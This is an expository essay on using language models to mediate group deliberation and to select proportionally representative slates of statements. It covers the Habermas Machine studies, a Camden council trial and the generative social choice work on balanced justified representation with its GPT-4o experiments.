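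Conformity is harder to rule out. Participants never met, and they wrote and voted in private, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment. In surveys afterwards, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but people are not very good at noticing that they have conformed. Participants also read a text labelled as the group's opinion, which they could have conformed to, and the control groups received nothing like it.

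Tessler and colleagues found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the initial views of the rest of their group. They infer that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift their perspective. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already moving towards the group liked its statement more as a result.

Groups shown more statements on the majority's side didn't move further towards the majority. This counts against the idea that repetition wore people down. It doesn't fit especially well with persuasion by the text either, since text that leaned further towards the majority might be expected to persuade more people. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the contents of the statements caused the movement, but their measure of leaning is a measure of content, and it didn't predict how far groups moved.

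Real learning would be the most welcome explanation. A statement that gives both sides' reasons could help someone see the point of a view they had dismissed, and participants often said they had learned about the issue and about other people's views. But the experiments didn't test knowledge, and the machine doesn't check facts. The agreement score would rise by the same amount whether someone had learned a good argument or picked up a false claim from another member.

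The evidence indicates that mediated statements produce some convergence in people's views that raw opinions don't. It doesn't show how much of this comes from better understanding and how much from the appeal of a well-written text presented as the group's own.

### Beyond the experiments

The experiments used contentious questions, but the researchers screened them first. A language model generated 10,000 candidates from examples the researchers had written, and they removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this lets an AI system set the political agenda. He also argues that the design reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Tessler accepted part of this criticism at the talk reported by The GovLab, where he called the approach "minimally deliberative" and said that it loses emotional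 cues and the bonds people form face to face.

No policy depended on the outcome of the experiments, so participants had little reason to exaggerate their opinions or hold out for better terms. All the participants lived in the UK. The researchers see no reason why this should affect the results, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether other populations would respond the same way.

A trial in the London borough of Camden, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, came closer to real decisions. It was the first test of Waves, a €1 million project led by the think tank Demos. Camden Council (2025) announced that it would use AI to give thousands of residents a say in adult social care. mySociety's *Waves trialling a new AI powered digital deliberation process to strengthen trust* describes technology intended to help participants find consensus and work through trade-offs, using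 the online platforms PSi and Remesh.

The discussions were very different from a session with the Habermas Machine. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. They talked to each other over Zoom and PSi, and part of the time could hear but not see one another. Some conversations had a trained facilitator. In others, the residents ran the discussion themselves, and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken.

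Demos doesn't describe a language model writing statements for the residents to endorse, and reminding people to speak hardly requires one. The trial therefore doesn't test whether the Habermas Machine's results hold when a council is listening. It does offer some evidence about doing without human facilitators. Between 83% and 93% of participants, depending on the session, agreed that they'd had opportunities to share their ideas in the self-run discussions. But some groups sat in silence at first, several people found 10 to 15 minutes too long, and one participant said that two others had hardly spoken and seemed nervous. Demos, which was reviewing its own project, concluded that the question was still open.

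Camden is fairly typical in using AI for something other than drafting common ground. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) summarises a review, carried out with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were sorting and summarising many comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation. In Cambridge, for example, an AI tool roughly halved the time it took to analyse responses to a public consultation. These uses can save a lot of work, but they don't involve residents approving a text on behalf of the group.

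### Who stays away

All of these results come from people who agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany about using AI for various tasks in deliberation. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and the drop was largest among people who were already sceptical of AI. However, they were reacting to a description and hadn't seen anything an AI mediator had written. Some might have changed their minds after trying one, but they would first have had to agree to take part.

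The virtual assembly matched the UK population on age, region and other demographic traits, but the researchers didn't select members to match the public's attitudes to AI. If AI sceptics tend to decline the invitation, the approval ratings could overstate how readily the public would accept the machine's statements. The problem would be worse on a question such as how to regulate technology, where distrust of AI is likely to correlate with particular political views.

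Other people may be willing to take part but find the format difficult. Participants in the Habermas Machine have five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion, which favours people who are used to arguing in writing. Sharoff discusses iDem, an EU-funded project that develops tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of the sentences they assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

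Language models could also help here by explaining the question in plainer words or turning a personal story into the kind of structured argument expected in official forums. The mediator would then be working from a text partly written by another model, and the person whose views it represented would need a way to check that the model had not changed their meaning.

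## How can a set of statements represent a group in proportion?

A group statement has to suit everyone, whereas the statements on a slate can contradict one another. Someone then has to decide which views get a statement. If an organiser picks the views by hand, or asks a chatbot to summarise the main positions, people whose view is missing can't check that the choice was fair.

In generative social choice, Fish and colleagues assume that a language model can answer certain queries perfectly, then prove what a voting process built on those queries guarantees. They test real models separately. The theorems don't depend on any particular model, so they should become more useful as models improve.

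### People, statements and queries

The mathematical model has n people, a slate of k statements, and a universe of possible statements. This universe includes every well-formed text on the topic, most of which nobody has written. Each person i has a utility uᵢ(α) for each statement α, which measures how accurately and completely the statement captures their view. Fish and colleagues treat a statement as expressing a whole viewpoint, not one point within it. The organisers choose k in advance, and a statement can appear on the slate more than once.

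Nobody can list the universe or ask people to rate all of it. The process can learn about it only through two kinds of query:

- The discriminative query DISC(i, α) returns uᵢ(α), person i's rating of statement α.
- The generative query GEN(S, r) takes a set of people S and a number r. It returns the statement α with the greatest possible r-th highest rating among the people in S.

If a statement's third-highest rating is 5, at least three people rate it 5 or more. So r is the number of people the statement has to please, and how much everyone else dislikes it doesn't affect the query's result.

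Suppose six people rate three statements from 0 to 6, and no other statements exist. Statement P takes one side of the abortion debate, Q takes the other, and V is vague.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| V | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The result of GEN for the whole group depends on r:

| r | r-th highest rating of P | Of Q | Of V | Result |
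|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | P or Q |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | P or Q |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | P |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | V |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | V |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | V |

At r = 1, the query can return a text that fits one person exactly but everyone else rejects. At r = 6, it maximises the lowest rating in the group, which is the Rawlsian rule again, and returns a text limited to what everyone can accept. The result switches to V at r = 4 because no four of these people share a strong opinion.

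### From committees to slates

Choosing k statements is much like electing a committee with k members. Aziz, Brill and colleagues studied elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). Electing the k candidates with the most approvals can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of voters approve the same k candidates and the other 49% approve different ones, the majority wins every seat.

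Aziz and colleagues reasoned that when n voters fill k seats, any group of n/k voters who agree on a candidate deserves a seat. A committee violates their condition, called justified representation (JR), if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate but none of them approves anyone on the committee.

A simple procedure always satisfies JR. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters. Suppose n/k voters all approve the same candidate, but none of them approves any winner. Their candidate had at least n/k approvals in every round, so each winner must have had at least as many. Each round therefore set aside at least n/k voters, and k rounds would have set aside everyone, including this group, which contradicts the assumption that none of them approves a winner.

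But JR allows some very lopsided committees. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 100 voters elect three candidates. Ninety-eight voters approve both A and B, one approves only C, and one approves only D. The procedure elects A, sets aside the 98 voters who approve it, and then elects C and D. This committee satisfies JR because all 98 approve A, but the other two voters fill two of the three seats.

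The same thing can happen with statements. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), which Fish and colleagues wrote with Niclas Boehmer, gives the example of nine people who share an opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite one. A slate that gives each opinion one statement of the same length satisfies a version of JR, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it to find out what the group thinks.

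One remedy is to let large groups have several representatives, by counting how many committee members each voter approves. Fish and colleagues instead limit how many people one statement can represent. They draw on a 1995 proposal by the political scientist Burt Monroe to divide voters into segments of equal size, each with its own representative. In the election above, each winner could then represent only 33 or 34 voters. If A, C and D win, at least 64 of the 98 voters who approve B get a representative they don't approve.

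Fish and colleagues prefer equal shares because people want one statement that captures their view well. They use a two-person example to show that adding up a person's ratings across the whole slate can favour statements that many people half agree with.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues call the resulting condition balanced justified representation (BJR). Let ω be a matching that gives each person i one statement ω(i) from the slate, with each statement going to n/k people, rounded up or down. A slate satisfies BJR if there is such a matching for which no group S, statement α and level θ meet all three of these conditions:

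1. The group is large enough: |S| ≥ n/k.
2. Its members all like α: uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S.
3. Its members all did worse: uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S.

The organisers divide the people into k equal shares and give each share one statement from the slate. A group big enough to fill a share has a justified complaint if all its members rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates the statement they were given below that level. The slate fails if every possible division leaves some group with a justified complaint.

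For the six people and k = 2, a share is three people. A slate that contains V twice gives everyone a statement they rate 3, but Ann, Ben and Cal all rate P at 5 or more. With θ = 5 they meet all three conditions, so the slate violates BJR. Dee, Eve and Fay also meet the conditions, with Q and θ = 4. Replacing one copy of V with P resolves the violation for Ann, Ben and Cal but not for Dee, Eve and Fay. The only slate that satisfies BJR is P and Q.

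BJR is much more demanding than a comparison of existing texts because α can be any statement in the universe. If P and Q weren't possible statements, choosing V twice would satisfy BJR.

#### Why there has to be a common level

It might seem simpler to count a complaint whenever a group's members would all prefer some statement to the ones they got. Fish and colleagues show that in some cases every slate would then fail. Suppose three people rate three statements in a circle, much as in Condorcet's paradox:

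| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three more people rate three other statements in the same pattern, and each trio rates the other trio's statements 0. With k = 3, a share is two people, and at least one trio gets at most one of its own statements. If that statement is X, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer Y. If it is Y or Z, another pair in the trio would both prefer a different one.

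BJR avoids the problem by counting a complaint only if some level is above every complaining member's old rating but not above any of their new ones. Switching to Y would raise person 2's rating from 1 to 2 and person 3's from 0 to 1. Any level above person 2's old rating of 1 is also above person 3's new rating of 1, so their complaint doesn't count.

BJR therefore has to treat one person's 5 as equal to another person's 5, the kind of comparison Arrow rejected. But it assumes less than averaging would, because only the order of the levels matters, so the organisers could relabel the scale with any other increasing numbers and get the same result. A habit of rarely giving more than a 3 can still affect the outcome, because the process will treat that person as hard to please.

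#### How much BJR guarantees

A group has no complaint if even one member is satisfied, so the guarantee is fairly weak for a group of exactly n/k people, but it is stronger for larger groups. Suppose k = 5 and 50 out of 100 people rate the same statement 5 or higher. Any 20 of them (n/k) would have a complaint if they all got statements they rate below 5. Under a slate that satisfies BJR, at most 19 of the 50 can therefore get such statements, and at least 31 get one they rate 5 or higher.

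Groups smaller than n/k have no guarantee of representation. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) give an example that uses a related condition. They selected four answers to the question of whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated people agreed that they should. The dissenters made up less than a quarter, so the condition did not entitle them to one of the four answers. Two cruder selection methods included dissenting answers and failed the condition because they gave the majority too few of the four places.

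Whether that is a failure depends on what the slate is for. A reader who wants to know which views exist might prefer the cruder methods. Organisers can protect smaller minorities by increasing k, but the slate then takes longer to read.

BJR can also underrepresent a group that is large enough to be represented. Fish and colleagues describe six people who need four statements. Three of them all approve the same two statements, and each of the other three approves only a statement of their own. The first three are half of the population, so they seem to deserve two statements. But a slate can satisfy BJR while giving them a single statement that only two of them approve. The third is then the only person left unsatisfied, and a complaint needs at least 6/4 people, which means two.

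### Process 1 and why it works

Fish and colleagues prove that a slate satisfying BJR always exists by showing how to build one. When k divides n evenly, their Process 1 works as follows:

1. Start with an empty slate and let S be everyone.
2. Run GEN(S, n/k) and add the resulting statement to the slate.
3. Run a discriminative query for each person in S to find the n/k people who rate the new statement highest. Match them to it and remove them from S.
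4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has k statements.

If k doesn't divide n, the shares differ by at most one person.

For the six people, the process first chooses the statement whose third-highest rating is greatest. That rating is 5 for P, 4 for Q and 3 for V, so the process adds P to the slate and removes Ann, Ben and Cal from the group. With only Dee, Eve and Fay left, the third-highest rating is the lowest, which is 0 for P, 4 for Q and 3 for V, so the process adds Q. Everyone then has a statement on the slate that they rate at least 4.

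Asking for one statement changes the result completely. With k = 1, the process runs GEN for all six people with r = 6 and returns V, whose lowest rating is 3, while the lowest ratings of P and Q are 0. The group hasn't changed its opinions, only the number of statements it can have. (BJR itself requires very little when k = 1, because a complaint then needs all six people. P alone would satisfy it.)

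With 100 people and five statements, Process 1 needs only five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones. It first looks for a statement that pleases 20 of the 100 people, then one that pleases 20 of the remaining 80, and so on. The last statement has to please all 20 people who are left. They may have little in common except that no earlier statement suited them well enough, so the last one may only be something they can all accept. BJR permits this if there is no statement they would all rate highly.

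The proof is similar to the one for JR. Take any group of at least n/k people who all rate some statement α at θ or more. Process 1 eventually removes everyone, so there is a first round in which it removes a member of this group. The whole group is still in S at the start of that round, so α's (n/k)-th highest rating within S is at least θ.

The query returns the statement that does best on this measure, so the winner's (n/k)-th highest rating is also at least θ. The process then removes the n/k people who rate the winner highest, all of whom rate it at least θ. One of them belongs to the group and now has a statement that reaches the level θ, so the group has no justified complaint. The same argument applies to every group, statement and level, so BJR holds.

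In the six-person example, Cal, Dee and Eve all rate V at 3. The process removes Cal in the first round with P, which he rates 5. The group's complaint fails at that point, whatever happens to Dee and Eve later.

The argument works for any number of possible statements. It requires perfect answers to both queries, but in the 2025 sequel Fish and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the errors grow.

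### When a query cannot include everyone

Process 1 starts with a generative query about the whole population. To answer it, a language model needs enough information to predict what each person would approve of, which can easily take hundreds of tokens per person. Models can read only a limited amount at once, which Fish and colleagues give as 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, and they note that models may use very long inputs poorly even when they fit. They therefore ask what happens if each generative query can include at most t people.

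If t is even slightly smaller than a share, no process can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. Suppose 100 people need five statements, so a share is 20 people, and each query can include up to 16. There is one popular statement that all 100 people approve. For every set of up to 16 people, there is also a narrow statement that exactly those people approve.

A query about 16 people can correctly return their narrow statement, because they all approve it and no other statement could do better among them, so the process may never find the popular statement. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 who approve nothing on the slate. Those people all approve the popular statement, so the slate violates BJR and also the weaker JR. Discriminative queries don't help, because they only work on statements the process has already found.

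In principle, queries about exactly 20 people would be enough. The process could run a query for every possible set of 20, then use discriminative queries to compare the results across the whole population. But a population of 100 has about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets, too many to query.

#### Why larger queries may not be enough

One might hope that slightly larger queries would remove the need to try so many sets. In the worst case they don't. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query includes at most an eighth of the population, no process can guarantee BJR with fewer than this number of them:

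(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

For 10,000 people and ten statements, the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁵ queries, even though each query can include 1,250 people, which is more than the 1,000 in a share.

The proof constructs a case in which queries miss the popular statements. It randomly assigns each of the 10,000 people one of five colours, which the process can't see. Each colour has roughly 2,000 members and a statement that they all approve. For every possible set of 500 people, there are also narrow statements that only they approve. A query about 1,250 people will include about 250 of each colour, so about 250 of them would approve any one colour's statement. Up to 500 of them can approve a narrow statement, so the query returns a narrow one.

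The process finds a colour's statement only if one of its queries includes more than 500 people of that colour. This is so unlikely that it would take an astronomical number of attempts. Otherwise, its ten narrow statements please at most 5,000 people. The remaining 5,000 belong to five colours, so at least 1,000 share a colour, which is enough for a justified complaint.

The theorem matters little for small groups. With 100 people and ten statements, the formula gives less than one query, so it rules nothing out. For large populations, it shows that splitting people into manageable batches can't always work, no matter how well the model answers each query. But Fish and colleagues call their examples contrived. The examples require an enormous supply of statements, each of which appeals to an arbitrary set of people and to nobody else, and real opinions presumably don't follow that pattern.

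### How random sampling can work

Pollsters can estimate a country's views from a sample whose size hardly depends on the country's population. Sampling is riskier for generative queries because they search through an enormous number of statements. If statements can appeal to any possible set of people, the search may find one that suits the sample perfectly and almost nobody else. A random sample is reliable only if people's ratings have enough structure to prevent this.

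Fish and colleagues measure that structure with the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of people that statements can split in every possible way. This means that for any subset, there is a statement that everyone in the subset rates at or above some level and everyone else in the set rates below it. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite.

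Suppose first that all opinions lie on a line from left to right, and that people rate a statement higher the closer it is to their own position. The people who rate a statement above some level occupy an unbroken stretch around it. With two people, a stretch can contain both, either one alone, or neither. With three, any stretch that contains the left and right people also contains the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2.

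Suppose opinions vary in three ways: socially conservative or liberal, fiscally conservative or liberal, and religious or secular. Each person and statement is then a point in three-dimensional space, and the people who rate a statement above a given level are those inside a ball centred on it. If four people are at the corners of a triangular pyramid, such a ball can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest. This is impossible for any arrangement of five people, so the VC dimension is 4.

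When the dimension is finite, Process 2 satisfies BJR with high probability. For a slate of five, each round works like this:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole population and keep the people whom earlier rounds haven't removed.
2. Run a generative query on them, with r equal to 19% of the original sample size.
3. Run a discriminative query for everyone still present, and remove the 18% of the population who rate the new statement highest.

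The small reductions from 20% leave room for sampling error. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, none of its members have been removed, and they all rate some statement 5 or more. With a large enough sample, the share of people who rate a statement at or above a given level is accurate to within one percentage point for every possible statement and level, so at least 19% of the sample also rates that statement 5 or more. The query must then return a statement that at least 19% of the sample rates 5 or more. At least 18% of the population gives this new statement such a rating, which is enough people for the removal step. After five rounds, 10% of the population is left, too few to have a complaint of their own, and the process distributes them to even up the shares.

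The sample size needed is at most a constant times

k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

where d is the VC dimension and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The number of people n doesn't appear, so the same sample size works for a city or a country.

The sample can still be very large. For the three-dimensional example with five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000, before multiplying by a constant whose value Fish and colleagues don't give. At a few hundred tokens per person, that is already millions of tokens. Doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample by more than 16. The result shows that generative queries needn't grow with the population, but it doesn't make them small enough for GPT-4o.

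Fish and colleagues don't measure the VC dimension of real opinions, but they argue that it is unlikely to be huge. On a left–right issue, for instance, it would be odd for many statements to attract both extremes and repel the centre. They also point out that limiting the length of statements makes the dimension finite, since there are only so many texts of a given length. For 50-word statements, this gives an upper limit of about 1,000, which would raise the figure of 12,000 to more than 600,000. The guarantee is therefore practical only if opinions have far more structure than a word limit provides.

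Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, studies a simpler problem where randomly sampled voters approve candidates from a fixed list. His best method needs a sample that grows roughly as k⁴, and he proves that some elections need at least on the order of k³ voters to satisfy JR. Process 2 differs somewhat because it also runs discriminative queries on people outside the sample. Still, the steep growth doesn't seem to come only from a loose proof. Approvals from real participatory budgeting elections required fewer voters than the worst case.

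Small changes in the definition of a fair share can also matter. Under JR, any group with at least 1/k of the voters has a claim. Under a stricter version, named after Henry Droop, any group with more than 1/(k + 1) has one. With five seats, the threshold falls from a fifth to a sixth. Kehne shows that no sample size can reliably satisfy the stricter version for every possible electorate. In the five-seat case, the ordinary threshold leaves a margin of one thirtieth of the voters to absorb sampling error, while the stricter one leaves none.

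Kraiczy and colleagues want a chatbot to consult simulated people while a user waits for an answer, so they avoid generative queries, each of which takes too many language model calls. Their basic method has each of n simulated people answer the question, then chooses k of the answers. Each person starts with a budget of 1. The method gradually lowers the rating a person must give an answer to count as its supporter. It adds an answer once its supporters' remaining budgets total at least n/k, and deducts n/k from those budgets. A group with two fifths of the population therefore has enough budget for two answers out of five.

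They also prove that a random sample of people can approximately represent a much larger population, assuming that ratings depend on positions in a shared space of opinions. But like Polis, their method only selects among individuals' answers. It doesn't penalize a slate for lacking an answer that combines two people's views if nobody gave one.

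## How well does the proportional method work with real models and people?

Process 1 satisfies BJR if its queries return perfect answers, which no language model can supply. Fish and colleagues therefore built both queries out of calls to GPT-4o, measured how accurate they were, and then used them to summarise American opinion on abortion. (Their paper dates from 2023, but the abortion study belongs to a later version. The original pilot was about chatbot personalisation.)

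Two surveys ran on 8 and 9 August 2024. In the first, 100 US residents answered four open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. GPT-4o had written these statements without seeing anyone's answers. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing, compared with the five minutes that Bakker and colleagues allowed in their 2022 study.

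### Predicting a rating

For a discriminative query, GPT-4o receives one person's partly completed survey. The survey contains that person's answers to the open questions, followed by the example statements with the person's ratings and explanations. It ends with a new statement, for which GPT-4o has to fill in the rating.

To choose a single digit as its answer, GPT-4o calculates a probability for every digit from 0 to 6. The program then averages the digits, weighted by these probabilities, so if 4 and 5 each have a 50% chance, the prediction is 4.5. Fractional predictions help because Process 1 has to pick the 20 people who like a statement best, and whole numbers would produce many ties.

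To test the predictions, the researchers hid one example statement at a time and left the other four in the prompt. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

The order of the predictions matters more than their exact size, because relabelling the scale doesn't change what Process 1 does. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions reflect how well a particular statement suits a particular person, not just which statements are popular or which people give high ratings. Their accuracy was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, and 87.4% when both came from the same person.

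Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart, so the process can reliably tell supporters of legal abortion from opponents. It may be less reliable when comparing several drafts that all support legal abortion, because the real differences between them could be smaller than the typical error.

### Finding people who could agree

The generative query was harder to build. Fish and colleagues first tried a single prompt that asked GPT-4o for the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating, where r is the number of people the statement has to please. The results hardly seemed to depend on r.

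The query combines two tasks. The model has to find r people who could agree on something, then write a statement for them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to work through both tasks in order, it wrote good statements but chose the people badly. The researchers therefore left the choice of people to an ordinary clustering program, which groups people by how similar they are:

1. GPT-4o condenses each person's answers into short points about what matters most to them, the details they mention and their background.
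2. The program picks 50 of these points at random. GPT-4o rates how closely each point matches each person's views, on a scale from 1 to 7, so that every person has a list of 50 numbers.
3. The program groups people whose lists are similar. In the first round it divides all 100 people into five groups of 20. It also forms two groups of five and two groups of ten around randomly chosen people.
4. For each group, GPT-4o identifies common themes and disagreements, decides what to include, and writes a statement in the first person. The aim is to make the lowest rating in the group as high as possible.
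5. Discriminative queries predict how everyone still in the process would rate each draft. The program keeps the draft with the highest 20th-best rating.

The process uses smaller groups as well because five or ten similar people can usually agree on something more specific than 20 can. Each round has one fewer group of 20 than the last, so the five rounds produce up to 35 drafts. A draft that loses in one round can win in a later one. The slate's statement against abortion, for instance, was drafted in the first round but didn't win until the third.

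To test the writing step, the researchers formed 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's drafts with the members' own three-sentence statements. They scored each text by the lowest rating anyone in the group was predicted to give it. A single draft beat all four members' statements 61.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than another participant's statement. The best of four drafts beat all four statements 79.0% of the time.

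These numbers need some caution because nobody in the groups rated the drafts. The discriminative query supplied all the ratings, so GPT-4o was in effect rating its own drafts. This especially affects the figure for the best of four, because the same predictions both picked the best draft and scored it, and a draft can win partly because the model has overestimated it. Comparisons with the members' own statements also need caution, because members didn't write them to win over anyone else.

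Another test used the same predictions to check the search for groups. The program had to find a statement that at least 20 of 80 randomly chosen participants would rate highly. A single group of ten produced a nearly perfect predicted result about half the time, but some attempts went badly, possibly because the ten people had unusual views. With four groups to choose from, the program almost always found a statement that 20 people were predicted to rate close to the maximum.

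### What people thought of the slate

The abortion study did ask real people about the results. Process 1 produced a slate of five statements from the first 100 participants' answers. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the written answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated all ten statements in random order. Both samples matched the US population on gender and voting in the 2020 presidential election, but were younger.

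Three of the five statements from Process 1 strongly support legal abortion as a private decision. One says abortion should be illegal in most cases. The last accepts abortion when the mother's life is in danger or after rape or incest, and calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies, but it doesn't say what the law should be in other cases. This statement came from the final round, which has to cover everyone who is left.

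The researchers then matched 20 people from the fresh sample to each statement, choosing the match that gave the highest average rating. They did the same for the baseline:

| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People represented "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People represented less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
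| Largest group found with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Eighty-four of 100 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. This is good evidence that the method works outside GPT-4o's own predictions, and it is stronger because the process generated the slate without using these people's answers.

The figure is still less impressive than it sounds. Participants rated how well each statement captured their view, but they weren't asked whether they felt represented by the slate. The researchers matched people to statements after seeing these ratings, so most people were matched with a statement they already liked. BJR allows this because it requires only that a suitable matching exists, but it means that any slate with a reasonable spread of opinions will score well. The average rating across all ten statements was just 2.74, mainly because people on each side gave low ratings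 to the other side's statements.

The single prompt is a fairer comparison, and it did almost as well as Process 1. Six more people out of 100 gave a top-two rating to their statement from Process 1 than to their statement from the single prompt. More than half the participants already gave the highest rating, which also left little room for either method to do better.

### What the theory adds

BJR measures more than satisfaction, so the researchers also looked for justified complaints, which here need at least 20 people. They used the statements on each slate as alternatives to those on the other.

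The largest group with a complaint against the Process 1 slate had five members. All five gave the top rating to the baseline's statement that abortion should be illegal in every case, and none gave it to the statement they were matched with. Nine people had a complaint against the baseline slate because they gave the top rating to a Process 1 statement that strongly supports legal abortion. Both groups are well short of 20, so neither slate failed the check. But the check can't establish that either slate satisfies BJR, because BJR covers every possible statement and the check tried only five alternatives for each slate.

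The nine complaints are what one would expect from a slate with too few statements for the majority. About 60 of the first 100 participants preferred one of the two example statements that strongly supported legal abortion. Process 1 gave that view three of the five places. The single prompt gave it two, and the other three went to legal abortion up to a certain point in pregnancy, a ban with exceptions, and a complete ban.

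Process 1 therefore divided the slate more proportionally, while the baseline covered a wider range of positions. A reader learns little from the three near-identical statements beyond the size of the majority, which a percentage could convey more briefly. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, identify this redundancy as a general weakness of BJR. They propose a stricter condition that also rules out a statement if it could be replaced with a more distinctive one and the slate would still satisfy BJR.

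About eight of the first 100 participants preferred an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. Process 1 gave them no statement of their own, although the baseline included a similar position. BJR permits this omission because the group was well short of the 20 people needed for a statement.

The theory's main contribution here is a standard for judging a slate and a procedure designed to meet it. It also gives organisers some reason to expect a proportional result on a new topic. The single prompt's success on abortion may not carry over to other topics, because Americans have argued about abortion in public for decades and GPT-4o could probably have described the main positions without the survey answers. A less familiar question would be a harder test of the single prompt.

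### Guarantees for imperfect answers

The original theorem doesn't cover cases where GPT-4o gets a prediction wrong. Fish and colleagues address these cases in their 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length, so that each group controls a share of the words.

Suppose 80 people have a limit of 160 words. Each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The new process first looks for drafts of various lengths that people would give the highest rating. It adds a draft if the people who would give it that rating control enough words to cover its length, then removes those people from the pool. When no draft has enough support, it lowers the required rating and tries again. The process therefore determines how many statements to include.

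The guarantee now depends on the size of four possible errors:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how far the ratings of a generated statement can fall below the requested level.
- γ is the share of the best statement's supporters that the generated one is sure to have.
- μ allows for a model that searches only among texts shorter than the limit. (GPT-4o often used fewer words than it was allowed.)

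With these errors, the method protects a group only if the group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size. Even then, all its members may have to accept statements up to 2β + δ points below the level they could have had.

If γ and μ are both 0.8, a group must be about 1.6 times the usual size. If β and δ are both one point, the permitted shortfall is three points. Everyone in a large group could then get a statement they rate 3, even though they would all rate another one 6. This is a very weak guarantee on a six-point scale. β is the largest prediction error, and the average error in the abortion survey was already 0.93, so some predictions must have been further off.

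The sequel also proves that no process using such queries can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. Better models could lower this limit by making smaller errors.

Typical results should be better than the worst case. The researchers simulated populations of 60 people with opinions on five issues, so they could calculate perfect answers and then add errors. With perfect answers, none of the 100 slates violated the condition. With one-point errors in the ratings (β and δ) and γ and μ at 0.85, 45 did. With two-point errors and γ and μ at 0.7, all 100 did, although the violations were much milder than the theorem allows.

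### City improvements and drug reviews

Fish and colleagues implemented the new process in a program called PROSE, which again uses GPT-4o. PROSE needs only some text from each person and a word limit, so people don't have to rate example statements. They tested it on four collections of existing comments. Three each contained 80 patients' reviews of a birth control pill or an obesity drug, with a limit of 160 words. The fourth contained 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, from a public consultation on Polis, with a limit of 164 words.

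In early tests, GPT-4o tended to give high scores to short, generic statements. PROSE therefore prompts it for two scores, one for how much the person would agree with the statement and one for how many of the person's specific points it includes. A statement that includes none of these points loses a full point.

The researchers couldn't ask the original writers to rate the slates, so GPT-4o judged those too. To make the judge more independent, they used a different prompt that worked through each person's views step by step before giving a score from 1 to 6. They also took 100 of the drafts PROSE had written in each test and counted how many gave some group a justified complaint. The table gives the average score for each slate, with the share of drafts that produced a complaint in brackets:

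| Comments | PROSE | Single prompt | Single prompt without the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all star ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, only extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 (14%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 (10%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average in all four tests. The researchers also tried two other methods, and 14 of the 16 comparisons between PROSE and an alternative were statistically significant. The advantage over a single prompt was larger than in the abortion study, which fits the idea that GPT-4o needs more help with less familiar opinions. But the two studies used different scales, prompts and judges, so this is only suggestive.

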